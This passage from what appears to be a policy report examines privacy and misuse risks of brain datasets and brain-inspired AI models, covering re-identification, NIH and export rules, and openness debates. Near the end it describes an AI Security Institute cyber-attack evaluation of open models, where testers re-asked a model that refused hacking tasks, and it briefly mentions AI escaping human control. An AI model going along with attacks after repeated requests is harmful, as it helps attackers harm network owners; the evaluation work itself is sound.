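and ranked the stretches from most to least similar. The correct one was among the top ten in 22% to 27% of cases, depending on the volunteer, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Its median position was between about 44th and 68th. With the smallest amounts of training data, the top-ten rate was only 4% to 6%, and it was still rising when the data ran out.

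The stretches start about two seconds apart, so neighbours overlap and several of the top ten may be nearly the same piece of audio. A hit therefore means that the decoder found roughly the right moment in 75 minutes of podcasts, not that it produced a transcript. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (2025) notes that an earlier system, which had 70% top-ten accuracy with other kinds of recording, is likewise of limited practical use because it needs the true speech among its options.

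Someone who stole the Cephalonauts files could not use them to learn what a volunteer thought after leaving the scanner. They also could not easily use the decoder on anyone else, because it was trained on more than 25 hours of one person's scans. People can also resist decoding. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas built a decoder that wrote out the gist of stories people heard, and it did much worse when they silently named animals or told themselves a different story.

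### What the access conditions prevent

Cephalonauts One is available under controlled access on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. The table separates the conditions that prevent an action from those that only forbid it under the terms.

| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| Log in, accept the terms and wait for approval | Prevents anonymous downloads from the site and allows the holder to refuse an applicant |
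| Don't try to identify the volunteers | Forbids it |
| Don't contact the volunteers | Forbids it |
| Don't provide information linking the data to protected medical information | Forbids it |
| Follow the rules of one's own institution and ethics reviewers | Depends on how closely they supervise |
| Redistribute only under the same conditions | Forbids passing on copies without the terms, but allows passing them on |

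The approval step is the only barrier. After that, Karavela has to rely on users' honesty and their fear of being caught, and it has no obvious way to notice a breach on a private computer.

The Cephalonauts redistribution clause is fairly loose. A user can give a colleague a copy if the colleague accepts the same terms, so Karavela may not know who has the data. EBRAINS forbids users from sharing human data outside their institution, and B(RAIN)2's *Privacy Policy & Terms of use*, which covers another collection of brain data, prohibits redistribution beyond its agreement.

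All the prohibitions that Collas and colleagues list protect the volunteers, and none limits military use, advertising or the training of AI. That is understandable, since the volunteers are the people Karavela owes a duty to, but it means that only the approval process could exclude a propaganda agency.

The contents of the files provide a stronger safeguard than the terms. Karavela releases processed measurements from inside the brain, and its list of contents includes no raw scan of the whole head. The measurements leave out the face, so nobody can use them to rebuild it. Jack Gallant's laboratory at Berkeley took this approach further. In *The Representation of Semantic Information Across Human Cerebral Cortex*, Deniz, Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues share arrays that let other scientists plot activity on a volunteer's cortex without the underlying anatomy. They provide full raw data only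 for a defined purpose that the volunteer has agreed to.

Many recordings of this kind are not gated. UC Berkeley's *Nature Story Listening 3T fMRI Data* (2023) contains scans of 11 people listening to autobiographical stories, and the university placed it in the public domain. Anyone can also download Narratives without an account. Someone denied the Cephalonauts One recordings could still use these datasets to study how brains respond to speech, though with much less data from each participant.

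### Faces in head scans

An ordinary MRI scan of the head includes the skin, so software can use it to reconstruct the person's face in three dimensions. In 2019, Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested how easily someone could identify research volunteers this way. They photographed 84 people who had been scanned, reconstructed their faces from the scans, and gave the photographs and reconstructions to commercial face-recognition software. The software picked the right scan for 70 of the 84 people (83%).

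The usual defence against identifying someone from a head scan is to delete or replace the face before sharing it. Schwarz's group tested this in 2021 on 157 volunteers. Face-recognition software matched 97% of the untouched scans to the right photograph. It still matched 28% to 38% after popular programs had removed the faces, because some of the head's shape remained.

Those figures come from a search among 157 people, and an attacker on the internet would have to search among far more. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* estimates the effect of group size with a simulation that gives each imaginary person a set of facial measurements, adds noise to imitate a damaged scan, and looks for the closest match. With the noise set so that 38.2% of matches are right among 157 people, only 0.9% are right among 500,000, because a larger group contains more lookalikes.

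The 0.9% success rate is about 4,500 times better than guessing, though still low enough to be reassuring when an attacker has a scan and no idea whose it is. Attackers can often narrow down the candidates, however. An employer who suspects that one of 157 staff took part in a study of depression has to search only those 157 people, and the success rate for a search of that size is 38%.

The information that accompanies scans, such as a volunteer's age or health, can also narrow a large search. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* examines this risk. Suppose the attacker starts with 500,000 adults spread evenly across 50 birth years. Knowing the volunteer's sex and year of birth leaves about 5,000 people. If the data gives sex and a ten-year age band instead, about 50,000 remain, and the change does little harm to most studies.

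People who run open archives tend to think the remaining risk is small. Anita Jwa works on the OpenNeuro archive in Russell Poldrack's laboratory at Stanford. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human data access policy* (2026), she objects to a draft US policy that could require controlled access for most human data, arguing that it doesn't match the current privacy risks of properly de-identified scans. The simulation supports her if the attacker has no shortlist. It is weaker support for opening a dataset in which membership alone reveals a diagnosis.

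### Patterns of activity as fingerprints

Even with the face removed, a brain scan can be matched to another scan of the same person. Emily Finn and colleagues at Yale showed this in 2015 with fMRI scans of 126 people, taken on two days. They divided each brain into 268 regions and calculated how closely the activity of every pair of regions rose and fell together, which gave 35,778 numbers per scan. They then compared each person's numbers from one day with everyone's from the other and picked the most similar set. This identified the right person 93% to 94% of the time when everyone was resting in both scans, and 54% to 87% of the time when people were doing different things in the two scans.

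An attacker can use this kind of match to name a volunteer only if another scan already has that person's name attached, and few people have had an fMRI scan outside research. The danger is that a match can link a volunteer's records across studies, such as a psychiatric history in one and a home region and occupation in another.

Blurring the measurements would make matching harder, but it would also blur the individual patterns that Karavela's decoders learn from. The company offers one version of its data on a standard brain surface, which evens out differences in anatomy, and another in each volunteer's own anatomical space. Someone might also match the second version to an ordinary hospital scan by the shape of the brain. There are only three volunteers, all scanned at the Paris Brain Institute, so an acquaintance who knew that someone had taken part would have a one-in-three chance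 of guessing which data were theirs.

### Risk-calibrated sharing

*Risk-calibrated sharing of human brain data* (Hendriks, Beckel-Mitchener and colleagues, *Brain*, 2026) proposes sorting datasets into lower, medium and higher risk using two criteria. The first is how sensitive the information is that someone could realistically infer from the data, such as future illness, behaviour or traits central to a person's identity. The second is how likely it is that someone could identify a participant or link the data to a group that might be harmed.

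The proposal grew partly out of a workshop run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Summary now available for BRAIN workshop*, the workshop aimed to find useful ways of grouping brain data by risk, and one panel dealt with harm to whole communities. The idea that brain data need special care had come up earlier. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *NEWG Meeting Summary* (2023) gives three reasons: sensitive inferences, especially ones that become possible later; stigmatised diseases; and re-identification.

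As safeguards, Hendriks and colleagues suggest collecting or sharing the data in ways that limit access, choosing a suitable form of consent, and governing how people use the data. They warn that restricting access or removing detail can make data less useful, and they consider the number of people with brain disorders a strong ethical reason to share. The examples below are one way to apply their scheme.

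| Risk | Example | Safeguards that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Short recordings of healthy adults, with no face and few personal details | Open download, if the volunteers agreed to it |
| Medium | Cephalonauts One | Approval of users, a ban on re-identification, consent that explains likely reuse |
| Higher | Detailed scans of psychiatric patients, with medical histories | Analysis on the holder's computers, with a review of each project |

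Cephalonauts One belongs in the middle because one of its two scores supports more open release and the other supports tighter control. The volunteers are healthy and listened to public radio, so little private information can be extracted from the recordings today. But the group is tiny, and 30 hours is enough to build a detailed model of each person's responses to language. Karavela's existing controls suit that middle level fairly well. Restricting the version in native anatomical space to researchers who need it would be an easy improvement.

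The first test depends on what science can do, and decoders are getting better. A dataset could move from medium to higher risk after thousands of people have downloaded it, when the holder can no longer tighten the terms. A laboratory using the scheme should therefore judge what people might infer from its data over the next ten or twenty years, which is much harder than judging what they can infer now.

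The proposal partly follows existing practice. A 2022 survey, *The spectrum of data sharing policies in neuroimaging data repositories*, found that archives had already developed different levels of control for different data, and that researchers largely chose which level to use. Shared categories would help an ethics committee see whether a laboratory had chosen its level for a reason or out of habit.

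Volunteers might accept more openness than committees expect. In a survey of 52 people who had taken part in NIH-funded brain research, most valued both rapid progress and privacy, but two-thirds put research first when they had to choose. They also wanted sharing practices that reduce misuse. People who volunteer for studies probably favour research more than the public does.

### Misuse by people with access

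In the best-documented misuse of data from large human cohorts, people obtained the data through the approval system, or with the help of someone who had, and then used it in ways the participants would have rejected. This misuse had little to do with recognising faces.

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed almost 12,000 American children with brain scans, genetic tests and questionnaires. The New York Times reported in January 2026 that fringe researchers had obtained its data despite NIH's safeguards and used the data to argue that some races are innately more intelligent than others. Cleveland State University had already dismissed a professor in 2022 after NIH found that he had broken its terms while using another cohort's genetic data for similar work.

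This could do harm without identifying any child, because the target was a group. The second test of Hendriks and colleagues covers such cases because it refers to groups, but a ban on re-identification does not. A penalty can stop a researcher from getting more data, but it can't take the papers' claims out of circulation.

UK Biobank holds health data on half a million people and has scanned the brains of about 100,000 of them. The Observer reported in 2023 that UK Biobank had given companies in the insurance business access to data, although it had assured the public during recruitment that insurers would not get any. UK Biobank replied that the projects were health research of the kind participants had agreed to. The companies had followed the approval process, so the dispute was about whether that process was consistent with what volunteers had been promised.

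These cases are a handful among many thousands of approved projects, and they don't show that controlled access is useless. Controlled access left a record of who had asked for the data and gave NIH a rule to enforce, whereas a public-domain dataset would have had no terms to break. The cases suggest that approval committees should closely examine an applicant's purpose, which Karavela's published conditions hardly address.

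### How a brain foundation model is trained

A company can also publish a model trained on recordings and keep the recordings private. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, explain how this differs from older medical AI. To build a seizure detector, experts used to mark thousands of pieces of EEG as "seizure" or "non-seizure". A brain foundation model starts with unlabelled recordings from many people. The developer hides short pieces of each recording and trains the network to fill them in from what came before and after. In a simple version, training reduces

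error = average of (predicted signal − recorded signal)² over the hidden parts

If the hidden values were 3 and 5 and the network predicted 4 and 5, the error would be (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. After many such puzzles, the network has learned how brain signals usually behave, and a developer can adapt it to a new task with few examples. Hanley and colleagues report that the model BrainWave needed only five examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease, and fewer than ten to distinguish children with ADHD from other children.

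The training data come from public research and clinical datasets, some decades old, and from companies' own devices. One training collection combines 16 public sets of MRI scans. The start-up Piramidal is testing a model with the Cleveland Clinic to help neurologists in intensive care, and Muse has put models into headbands that people wear while they sleep.

Companies don't depend entirely on public recordings. Tom's Hardware's *Basement lab produces 10,000 hours of neural data for thought-to-text research* describes how the firm Conduit recorded its own dataset. Its model began to work across different people once it had about 4,000 to 5,000 hours of data. Withholding a 90-hour dataset such as Cephalonauts One would hardly slow a company that can record this much, although few universities could do the same.

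### What a model might reveal

Models that can learn from five examples are valuable for rare diseases, but they also make it easier to infer private information from brain recordings. A headband company that collected sleep recordings for another purpose could later search them for signs of dementia, without the thousands of labelled cases this used to require.

The results would often be wrong. Suppose 1% of an insurer's 10,000 customers have early Alzheimer's, and a detector catches 90% of them and correctly clears 90% of the rest. It would flag 90 of the 100 people who are ill and 990 of the 9,900 who are not, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. The insurer might still use such a list, and that would harm the 990 healthy people on it.

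Emotions are harder to read from EEG than the marketing of some headsets implies. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined ten networks to identify which of nine emotions a video was meant to evoke, using EEG from 123 people. They scored 69%, averaged equally over the emotions, compared with 63% for the best earlier method and 11% for guessing. Much of what such networks learn seems to be whether a clip is pleasant or unpleasant. The dataset has only 28 clips, so the networks may partly be recognising the clips rather than the emotions. Identifying emotions evoked by videos in a laboratory is also much easier than identifying a person's mood at work.

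### Whether weights can leak recordings

Publishing a model's weights doesn't automatically publish its training data, although *WARP* showed that the approximate mix of that data can be inferred from the weights. An attacker who has a recording of one person could use a membership test to find out whether the model was trained on it. The attacker hides parts of the recording and checks how well the model fills them in. If the model does much better than on similar recordings of other people, the recording was probably in its training data.

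The attacker must already have the recording, so the test reveals only whether it was in the model's training data. This matters little if the model was trained on a general collection of healthy adults, but it would disclose a diagnosis if the model was trained only on patients from an epilepsy clinic.

Models sometimes memorise whole examples too. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the image model Stable Diffusion to generate 175 million pictures from captions common in its training data, and found about a hundred that nearly duplicated training images. Most of those training images had appeared in the data many times. Brain recordings are noisy and rarely duplicated, which should make memorisation less likely. But a dataset with 30 hours from each of three people gives a network far more opportunity to learn the patterns of an individual than one with ten minutes from each of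 thousands.

If a human model, like the MICrONS mouse model, had a shared core and a separate part for each individual, the separate parts would in effect describe named or identifiable people, and the developer could publish the core without them. Developers can also add noise during training to limit how much any one person's data affects the weights, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate. Neither measure helps a volunteer who withdraws consent after others have downloaded the weights.

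Consent is a weak point of the approach, since someone who agreed to an epilepsy study in 2005 can't have agreed to a commercial foundation model. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* that treats neural data as a category needing its own protection and calls for explicit consent and transparency. Cephalonauts One meets that standard reasonably well because its volunteers consented to data sharing. Many of the old recordings used in foundation models would have trouble meeting it, even when their licences allow reuse.

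### Models that predict responses to media

Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts the fMRI activity that a person would show in response to a video, a sound recording or a text, whereas a decoder uses a brain scan to infer what the person heard. Meta says the model's predecessor was trained on scans of four people, while TRIBE v2 uses data from more than 700 healthy volunteers and can make predictions for new people and languages without further training. The company hopes the work will help treat neurological conditions and improve AI systems.

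This is the closest existing equivalent to the propaganda tool described at the start. A campaign could use it to test a thousand versions of an advertisement overnight without scanning anyone.

Some evidence suggests that real brain scans contain useful information about persuasion. In 2012 Emily Falk and colleagues showed smokers three television campaigns for a telephone helpline. Activity in one area at the front of the brain predicted which campaign would produce the biggest rise in calls from the public, while the smokers' own opinions did not. But the study compared only three campaigns, and it used measured activity. A model's prediction of that activity could miss the part of the response that mattered.

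There is no clear public evidence yet that TRIBE v2 makes content more persuasive, and its accuracy at predicting brain scans doesn't show that it does. A convincing test would have one team choose advertisements with the model and another choose them by ordinary methods, then compare how audiences behaved. The ordinary methods are hard to improve on, because an online advertiser can show two versions to 10,000 people each and count the clicks by evening. Clicks measure the behaviour the advertiser cares about, while brain activity is at best a clue to it. For now, the published model seems to add little risk of misuse by anyone who can run such tests. It might add more when someone can't test in public, such as a foreign government preparing a single fake broadcast.

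Meta released the weights under a non-commercial licence, which keeps law-abiding advertising agencies from using the model in their business. The licence doesn't restrict Meta, which owns the model and earns nearly all its money from advertising, and it may not bind armies or government propaganda offices. Meta and propaganda offices have the most obvious reasons to misuse the model.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

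Stanford is planning a much larger dataset. In November 2026, it announced that it would record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people and use the recordings to train a model of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists plan to collect the data over five years, and that questions remain about whether the model is feasible or useful.

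Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned rounds of experiments, each adding another kind of mental activity. In the first round, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Researchers scan the same people with a very strong MRI magnet to see where activity occurs, and with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields to see when it occurs.

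That comes to about 140 hours per person, nearly five times as much as in Cephalonauts One. The content is also more personal, because each volunteer describes scenes in their own words, whereas a podcast is the same for everyone. If the team keeps the audio, a volunteer's voice could identify them more easily than any brain scan. Under the scheme of Hendriks and colleagues, the hours per person and the personal responses together would put the full dataset near the top of the medium level or above it.

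The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute lists open science among the project's themes. One of the project's leaders is Poldrack, whose laboratory helps run OpenNeuro, so the team has plenty of experience sharing scans openly. It could still provide processed brain activity under controlled access, allow use of audio and raw head scans only on Stanford's own computers, and release the shared part of the model more widely. Because most of the recording hasn't happened yet, Stanford can still ask each volunteer about these options separately, including whether companies may train models on their data.

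## United States rules that require brain data to be shared and rules that restrict it

An American laboratory that takes money from NIH has to plan to share its data, while other rules limit who abroad can get data about people. The NIH requirement also covers animal data, but the limits on foreign access mostly don't.

### The duty to share

NIH's data-sharing policy took effect on 25 January 2023. It applies to all research that NIH funds or carries out that produces scientific data, whatever the size of the grant. NIH (2020) defines scientific data as recorded facts of high enough quality to validate and replicate the findings, whether or not the researchers publish a paper. Laboratory notebooks, preliminary analyses and physical specimens don't count.

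A wiring map or a set of recordings clearly fits that definition. A trained computational brain model fits it less well, because its parameters are calculated from data rather than recorded. A laboratory could argue that it had met the requirement by depositing the recordings, even if it kept the model private.

Each applicant to NIH submits a plan that should "maximize the appropriate sharing" of data, and the approved plan becomes a condition of the grant. NIH chose this over a uniform requirement, although many people who commented on the draft wanted sharing to be the default. A laboratory that breaks its plan can lose the grant and may find the next one harder to get. It must share the data when the related paper comes out or when the funding ends, whichever is sooner, so it can't withhold them indefinitely by not publishing.

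The BRAIN Initiative, the US government's programme to develop tools for studying the brain, is stricter about where the data go. NIH's *Notice of Data Sharing Policy for the BRAIN Initiative* (2019) requires anyone who applied for funding after 1 March 2020 to use the initiative's archives, and generally expects a deposit every six months. The archive keeps the files private until the paper appears or the award ends. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Data Science and Informatics*, that policy remains in effect. The current instructions, NIH's *BRAIN Data Repository Requirements*, assign each kind of data to an archive, but they mention only the final deadline and not the six-monthly deposits.

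| Data | Archive |
|---|---|
| Electron microscope images of brain tissue | BossDB |
| Recordings of individual cells | DANDI |
| MRI scans | OpenNeuro |
| EEG and magnetic recordings of people | NEMAR |
| Recordings from electrodes inside people's brains | DABI |

The DANDI row matters most for AI because it covers repeated recordings of animals as they learn. A BRAIN-funded laboratory that makes such recordings has to plan to deposit them.

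### Whether a risk of speeding up AI could be an exception

NIH accepts "legal, ethical, or technical" reasons for sharing less data. It changed the final policy to make clear that these reasons can apply to animal data too. A laboratory with mouse recordings could therefore argue, in principle, that publishing the recordings would be unethical because doing so might speed up the development of dangerous AI.

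The laboratory would have to make that argument briefly, because the shorter plan format that NIH (2026) introduced in February allows 300 words for all limits on sharing. Applicants must also give a specific reason. NIH's published examples of good reasons include limits in volunteers' consent, risks to their privacy or safety, legal restrictions and data that are impractical to digitise. None of these examples concerns what other people might build with the data, but NIH may accept other reasons.

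Staff at the NIH institute funding the research assess the plan. To persuade them, an applicant would probably need to show that releasing the dataset carried a real marginal risk. That would be very hard for another map of mouse cortex. It would be easier for a dataset that followed individual synapses through training, though nobody has demonstrated that risk either.

NIH also has an interest in AI. In February 2026 its *BRAIN Initiative* (2026) invited proposals to join its archives into one system, under a title that includes "NeuroAI Integration". NeuroAI is research that uses neuroscience to improve AI or AI to study the brain. An applicant who cited faster AI as a harm might therefore be asking NIH to guard against something it hopes to encourage. The policy's wording could allow the exception, but an applicant would be unwise to count on getting it.

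### The ban on six countries

On 4 April 2025 NIH closed its controlled-access repositories to institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The ban, in NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), depends on the institution's location rather than the researcher's nationality, so it applies to an American working at a university in Shanghai but not to a Chinese citizen working at an American university.

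NIH's ban on access from countries of concern covers only repositories where someone reviews each request before releasing data. Under standards NIH (2025) issued in September, a repository is covered if NIH supports it, it provides long-term storage or access, and federal employees approve the requests, either directly or through a partner system. The list of covered repositories has grown from 21 (University of Marburg, *Researchers from China and five other 'countries of concern' barred from NIH*, 2025) to 43 (USC, *NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories*, 2026).

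NIH has applied the ban to brain scans. In May 2026 a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University asked for data from the Human Connectome Project's study of brain development. Jenn (2026) replied on the project's mailing list, in *Data Access Request for HCP-Development Dataset*, that the archive holding the data would not approve Chinese institutions. The refusal also applied to the project's data on ageing and disease. Despite the project's name, its scans show large bundles of nerve fibres rather than connections between individual cells.

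The ban also halted existing projects with collaborators in the six countries, according to the University of Marburg page. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* lists adolescent brain development and Alzheimer's disease among the subjects affected. But the same professor in Xi'an can still download scans from OpenNeuro, which doesn't review requests in advance.

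American scientists also face new obstacles. According to Michelman (2026), in *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville, went to download data from the ABCD study of adolescents in spring 2025 and found that a federal security standard for highly sensitive data now applied. The standard has more than 110 requirements, and the study's researchers told The Transmitter that bringing repositories up to it could cost an institution hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. According to ABCD Study's *Data Sharing*, scientists whose institutions don't plan to build such systems will have another way to access the data.

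People who get access must accept strict terms. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) requires a senior, permanent employee to apply and describe the planned research. Approval lasts at most 12 months. Users may not identify participants or share the data with anyone outside the approved request, and they normally have to destroy their copies at the end. Companies and universities can both apply. An AI company in California would have to explain its project, but the standard terms don't require the committee to consider whether the project would speed up AI.

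One NIH rule limits the use of controlled-access data for generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh. NIH is concerned that a model could memorise human genetic data and reveal it to users.

### A draft that would cover most head scans

A draft policy that NIH (2025) published in December would extend the ban to far more brain data. NIH-funded researchers would have to put new images of the human face or head under controlled access. Images with the face removed would still be covered, because the definition includes images showing how the head's interior works, such as fMRI. Repositories would have to review requests, check identities and restrict sharing with the six countries, so a website that only asks users to register wouldn't qualify.

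Under the draft, researchers could still publish scans openly if the volunteers had explicitly agreed to that and the researchers' institution judged the risk very low. Data already shared could stay open, and all animal data are exempt. The draft's effect therefore depends on how many volunteers give that consent and how cautious universities are. Comments closed on 18 March 2026 and are collected in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026).

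### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

NIH's ban is based on a broader Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, most of which took effect on 8 April 2025. The rule prohibits Americans from selling or licensing large amounts of sensitive personal data to the six countries, or to people and companies closely tied to them. It also sets security conditions for some deals with suppliers, employees and investors. The rule applies even if names have been removed from the data.

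The rule has no separate category for brain data. In most cases scans and EEG would probably count as personal health data, which the rule, as quoted by NIH, defines as information that "indicates, reveals, or describes" someone's physical or mental health. The rule applies to health data once a deal, or several deals over 12 months, involves more than 10,000 Americans, but for human genetic data the threshold is 100 people.

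Few brain datasets are that large. The ABCD study exceeds both thresholds because it has data from almost 12,000 children, including their genetic tests. Stanford's planned dataset of 100 volunteers is far below the threshold for health data. The rule is more likely to cover a company that sells sleep-tracking headbands and has recordings from 50,000 customers.

Much academic sharing falls outside the rule for other reasons. The rule exempts transactions carried out under a federal grant, and it doesn't treat data as sensitive once they are lawfully available to everyone in an unrestricted, open-access repository. It also generally doesn't cover research collaborations that involve no payment, because it is aimed at commercial deals. Its clearest effect on brain research so far is that NIH used it as the basis for closing its own repositories.

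### Export control

Export controls could in principle reach animal data and brain models, since they don't depend on whose brain the information came from. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the government to identify emerging technologies essential to national security. On 19 November 2018, the Commerce Department published a list of 14 broad candidates and asked for comments. Brain-computer interfaces were one of the 14, and "brain modelling" appeared under AI as an example use of neural networks and deep learning.

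The notice imposed no restrictions, and the department wrote that it did not want to extend its powers to fundamental research. Later controls were much narrower than the list. In January 2020 the department restricted certain software that uses neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. In October 2021 it again requested comments on brain-computer interfaces, asking whether and how to control them, but by the end of 2024 it had issued no controls specific to them. In January 2025 it announced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed AI models, but not on published weights. In May 2025 it said it would drop the rule.

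Even an export control on brain models would normally not cover published ones. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's main export rules, most unclassified technology and software are exempt once someone has made them public without restricting further distribution. Posting them on a public website is enough. The regulations also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. A laboratory can therefore discuss unpublished results with a colleague in Beijing if it intends to publish them.

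These exclusions follow a 1985 presidential directive, which says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible and that the government should classify anything it needs to keep secret. Free speech protections also make control harder, as the government found when it tried to restrict publication of encryption code.

The exclusions give a laboratory a small reason to be less careful, because releasing a model openly avoids the question of whether export rules apply. If the laboratory keeps the model private, or gives it only to approved users who may not pass it on, the model isn't "published" and the rules may apply. The laboratory could usually still send it abroad, because most items that aren't on the control list need no licence for most destinations.

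### A mouse connectome and human scans from the same laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory with BRAIN Initiative money maps a block of mouse cortex and takes fMRI scans of 200 American adults. It collects no genetic data.

| Rule | Mouse connectome | Human scans |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and BRAIN sharing policies | Deposit in BossDB by publication or the end of the grant | Same deadline; OpenNeuro, or a controlled archive if consent or privacy requires it |
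| NIH's ban on six countries | Doesn't apply | Applies if the scans go into a listed controlled-access repository |
| NIH's December 2025 draft | Exempt | Controlled access, unless volunteers explicitly agreed to open release and the risk is very low |
| Justice Department rule | Doesn't apply, as it isn't about people | 200 people is far below 10,000, and the federal grant gives a further exemption |
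| Export control | Outside it once openly published | Outside it once openly published |

The laboratory would have to release the connectome to everyone, including a Chinese military institute, unless NIH accepted a reason for withholding it. It can choose where to deposit the scans. A university in China can download them today if they are on OpenNeuro but can't get them from the NIMH Data Archive, where a company in Texas could apply for access.

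If the laboratory also builds a model that learns as a mouse does, it would have to share the recordings behind the model. The data policy probably wouldn't require it to publish the model itself, though no rule in the table would prevent it from doing so.

### The harms the rules address

NIH wrote its sharing policies to make research easier to check and reuse. The restrictions protect research volunteers and keep Americans' data from hostile governments, which might use it for spying, blackmail or influence campaigns. The 2024 executive order behind the Justice Department rule also warns that large collections of personal data could help those countries build better AI, which they could then use to exploit the data further. That concern applies to a foreign model trained on thousands of Americans' EEG recordings, but not to one that uses a learning rule found in mice.

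The Commerce Department's 2018 list came closer to addressing the risks of brain-inspired AI, because it treated brain modelling as a form of AI. But its purpose was to preserve an American advantage over rivals. Brain-inspired AI could escape human control as easily from a laboratory in California as from one in Beijing, and export controls don't restrict what the Californian laboratory does within the United States.

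None of these rules addresses that fear, and the sharing policy works against people who have it. A university that takes NIH money to record animals as they learn must plan to release the recordings, which a company such as Flourish can then download.

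## How the risks differ from those of open machine-learning code and weights

AI researchers have argued about what to publish since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but withheld the weights of its larger versions for fear that people would use them to write fake news and fake product reviews. Their arguments also help in judging brain research. Anyone can copy a published connectome of a whole mouse brain, a public brain simulation, the published code of a new method for training AI, or the open weights of a capable AI model. These releases differ in how soon someone could do harm with them and how much work that would take.

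### Research on openness in AI

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes openness about code, scientific ideas, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals, each of which has different consequences. He expected a little more openness to speed up AI only modestly, and worried more about its effect on competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader has only a small advantage and can't spend an extra six months making its AI safe without a less careful rival overtaking it.

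On this view, the main danger of publishing the brain's learning algorithm would be that every AI company would get it at once. If the algorithm were kept secret, the company that held it might gain enormous power. Openness doesn't always prevent that. Bostrom describes a race in which computing power is plentiful and AI lacks only one last idea, so a small group could take everything others have published, add the missing idea and win. Flourish could try this with brain research, since it can read everyone else's neuroscience and has no duty to publish its own.

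In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or if they can't apply it. The biggest gains go to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A new idea mostly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves. Code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

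For a mouse connectome, this zone is narrow. A group would need neuroscientists, machine-learning researchers and a lot of computing power to improve AI using the map, and a group with all three might be able to pay for its own map, as Flourish could at E11 Bio's target price.

Computer security experts often publish software flaws because the maker can usually fix them within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume their field works the same way. Nobody could send out a patch against a better learning algorithm. Publishing brain data would help the defending side only if safety researchers learned more from it than AI developers did, as Byrnes hopes they would from wiring maps. Most of Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis concerns deliberate attacks, but an appendix adapts it to accidents by replacing the attackers with careless users. The accident version fits brain-inspired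 AI better, because the fear is that a company will lose control of its AI without meaning any harm.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. An assessor identifies the threat and who poses it, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of the risk the release adds, considers how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

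They also tried the procedure themselves in 2024. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, since hackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found the added risk considerable for fake sexual images, because open image models let people with no special skill make such pictures of a particular person.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by comparing a model with what was already available. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

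Kapoor and colleagues leave AI takeover out of their analysis, so their procedure suits a propaganda model or a copied drone circuit better than the fear that a release will speed up AI. A strict test of marginal risk also works less well when many laboratories make similar releases. Each new map of mouse cortex adds only a little to MICrONS, so each would pass, even if together they revealed something important. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not justify a publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and should instead consider what they would want the whole field to do.

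Instead of releasing a file, a developer can offer structured access, which Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes as controlled use at arm's length. The developer keeps the system on its own computers, limits what people can do with it and stops them from modifying it. This suits brain simulations well, because a user can submit a picture or a taste and receive the resulting activity without having a copy of the program.

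Offering access only through queries protects a connectome less well than it protects model weights, because every answer reveals part of the connectome itself. Suppose a server lists one neuron's connections per request and allows each user 1,000 requests a day. One user could copy the fly connectome, with its 139,255 neurons, in about 20 weeks. Copying the connections of a mouse's 70 million neurons would take one user 192 years, but a group with 1,000 accounts could do it in ten weeks.

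### The work between a file and a harmful use

A criminal can use a capable open model on the day its weights come out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, has roughly 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 38 H100 chips, which people can rent instead of buying.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an idea of what misuse costs. AISI built a simulated company network with no active defenders and a 32-step attack on it that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11. A full-length attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and $85 with the closed Claude models used for comparison. When V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with separate hacking tasks,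 the testers asked again.

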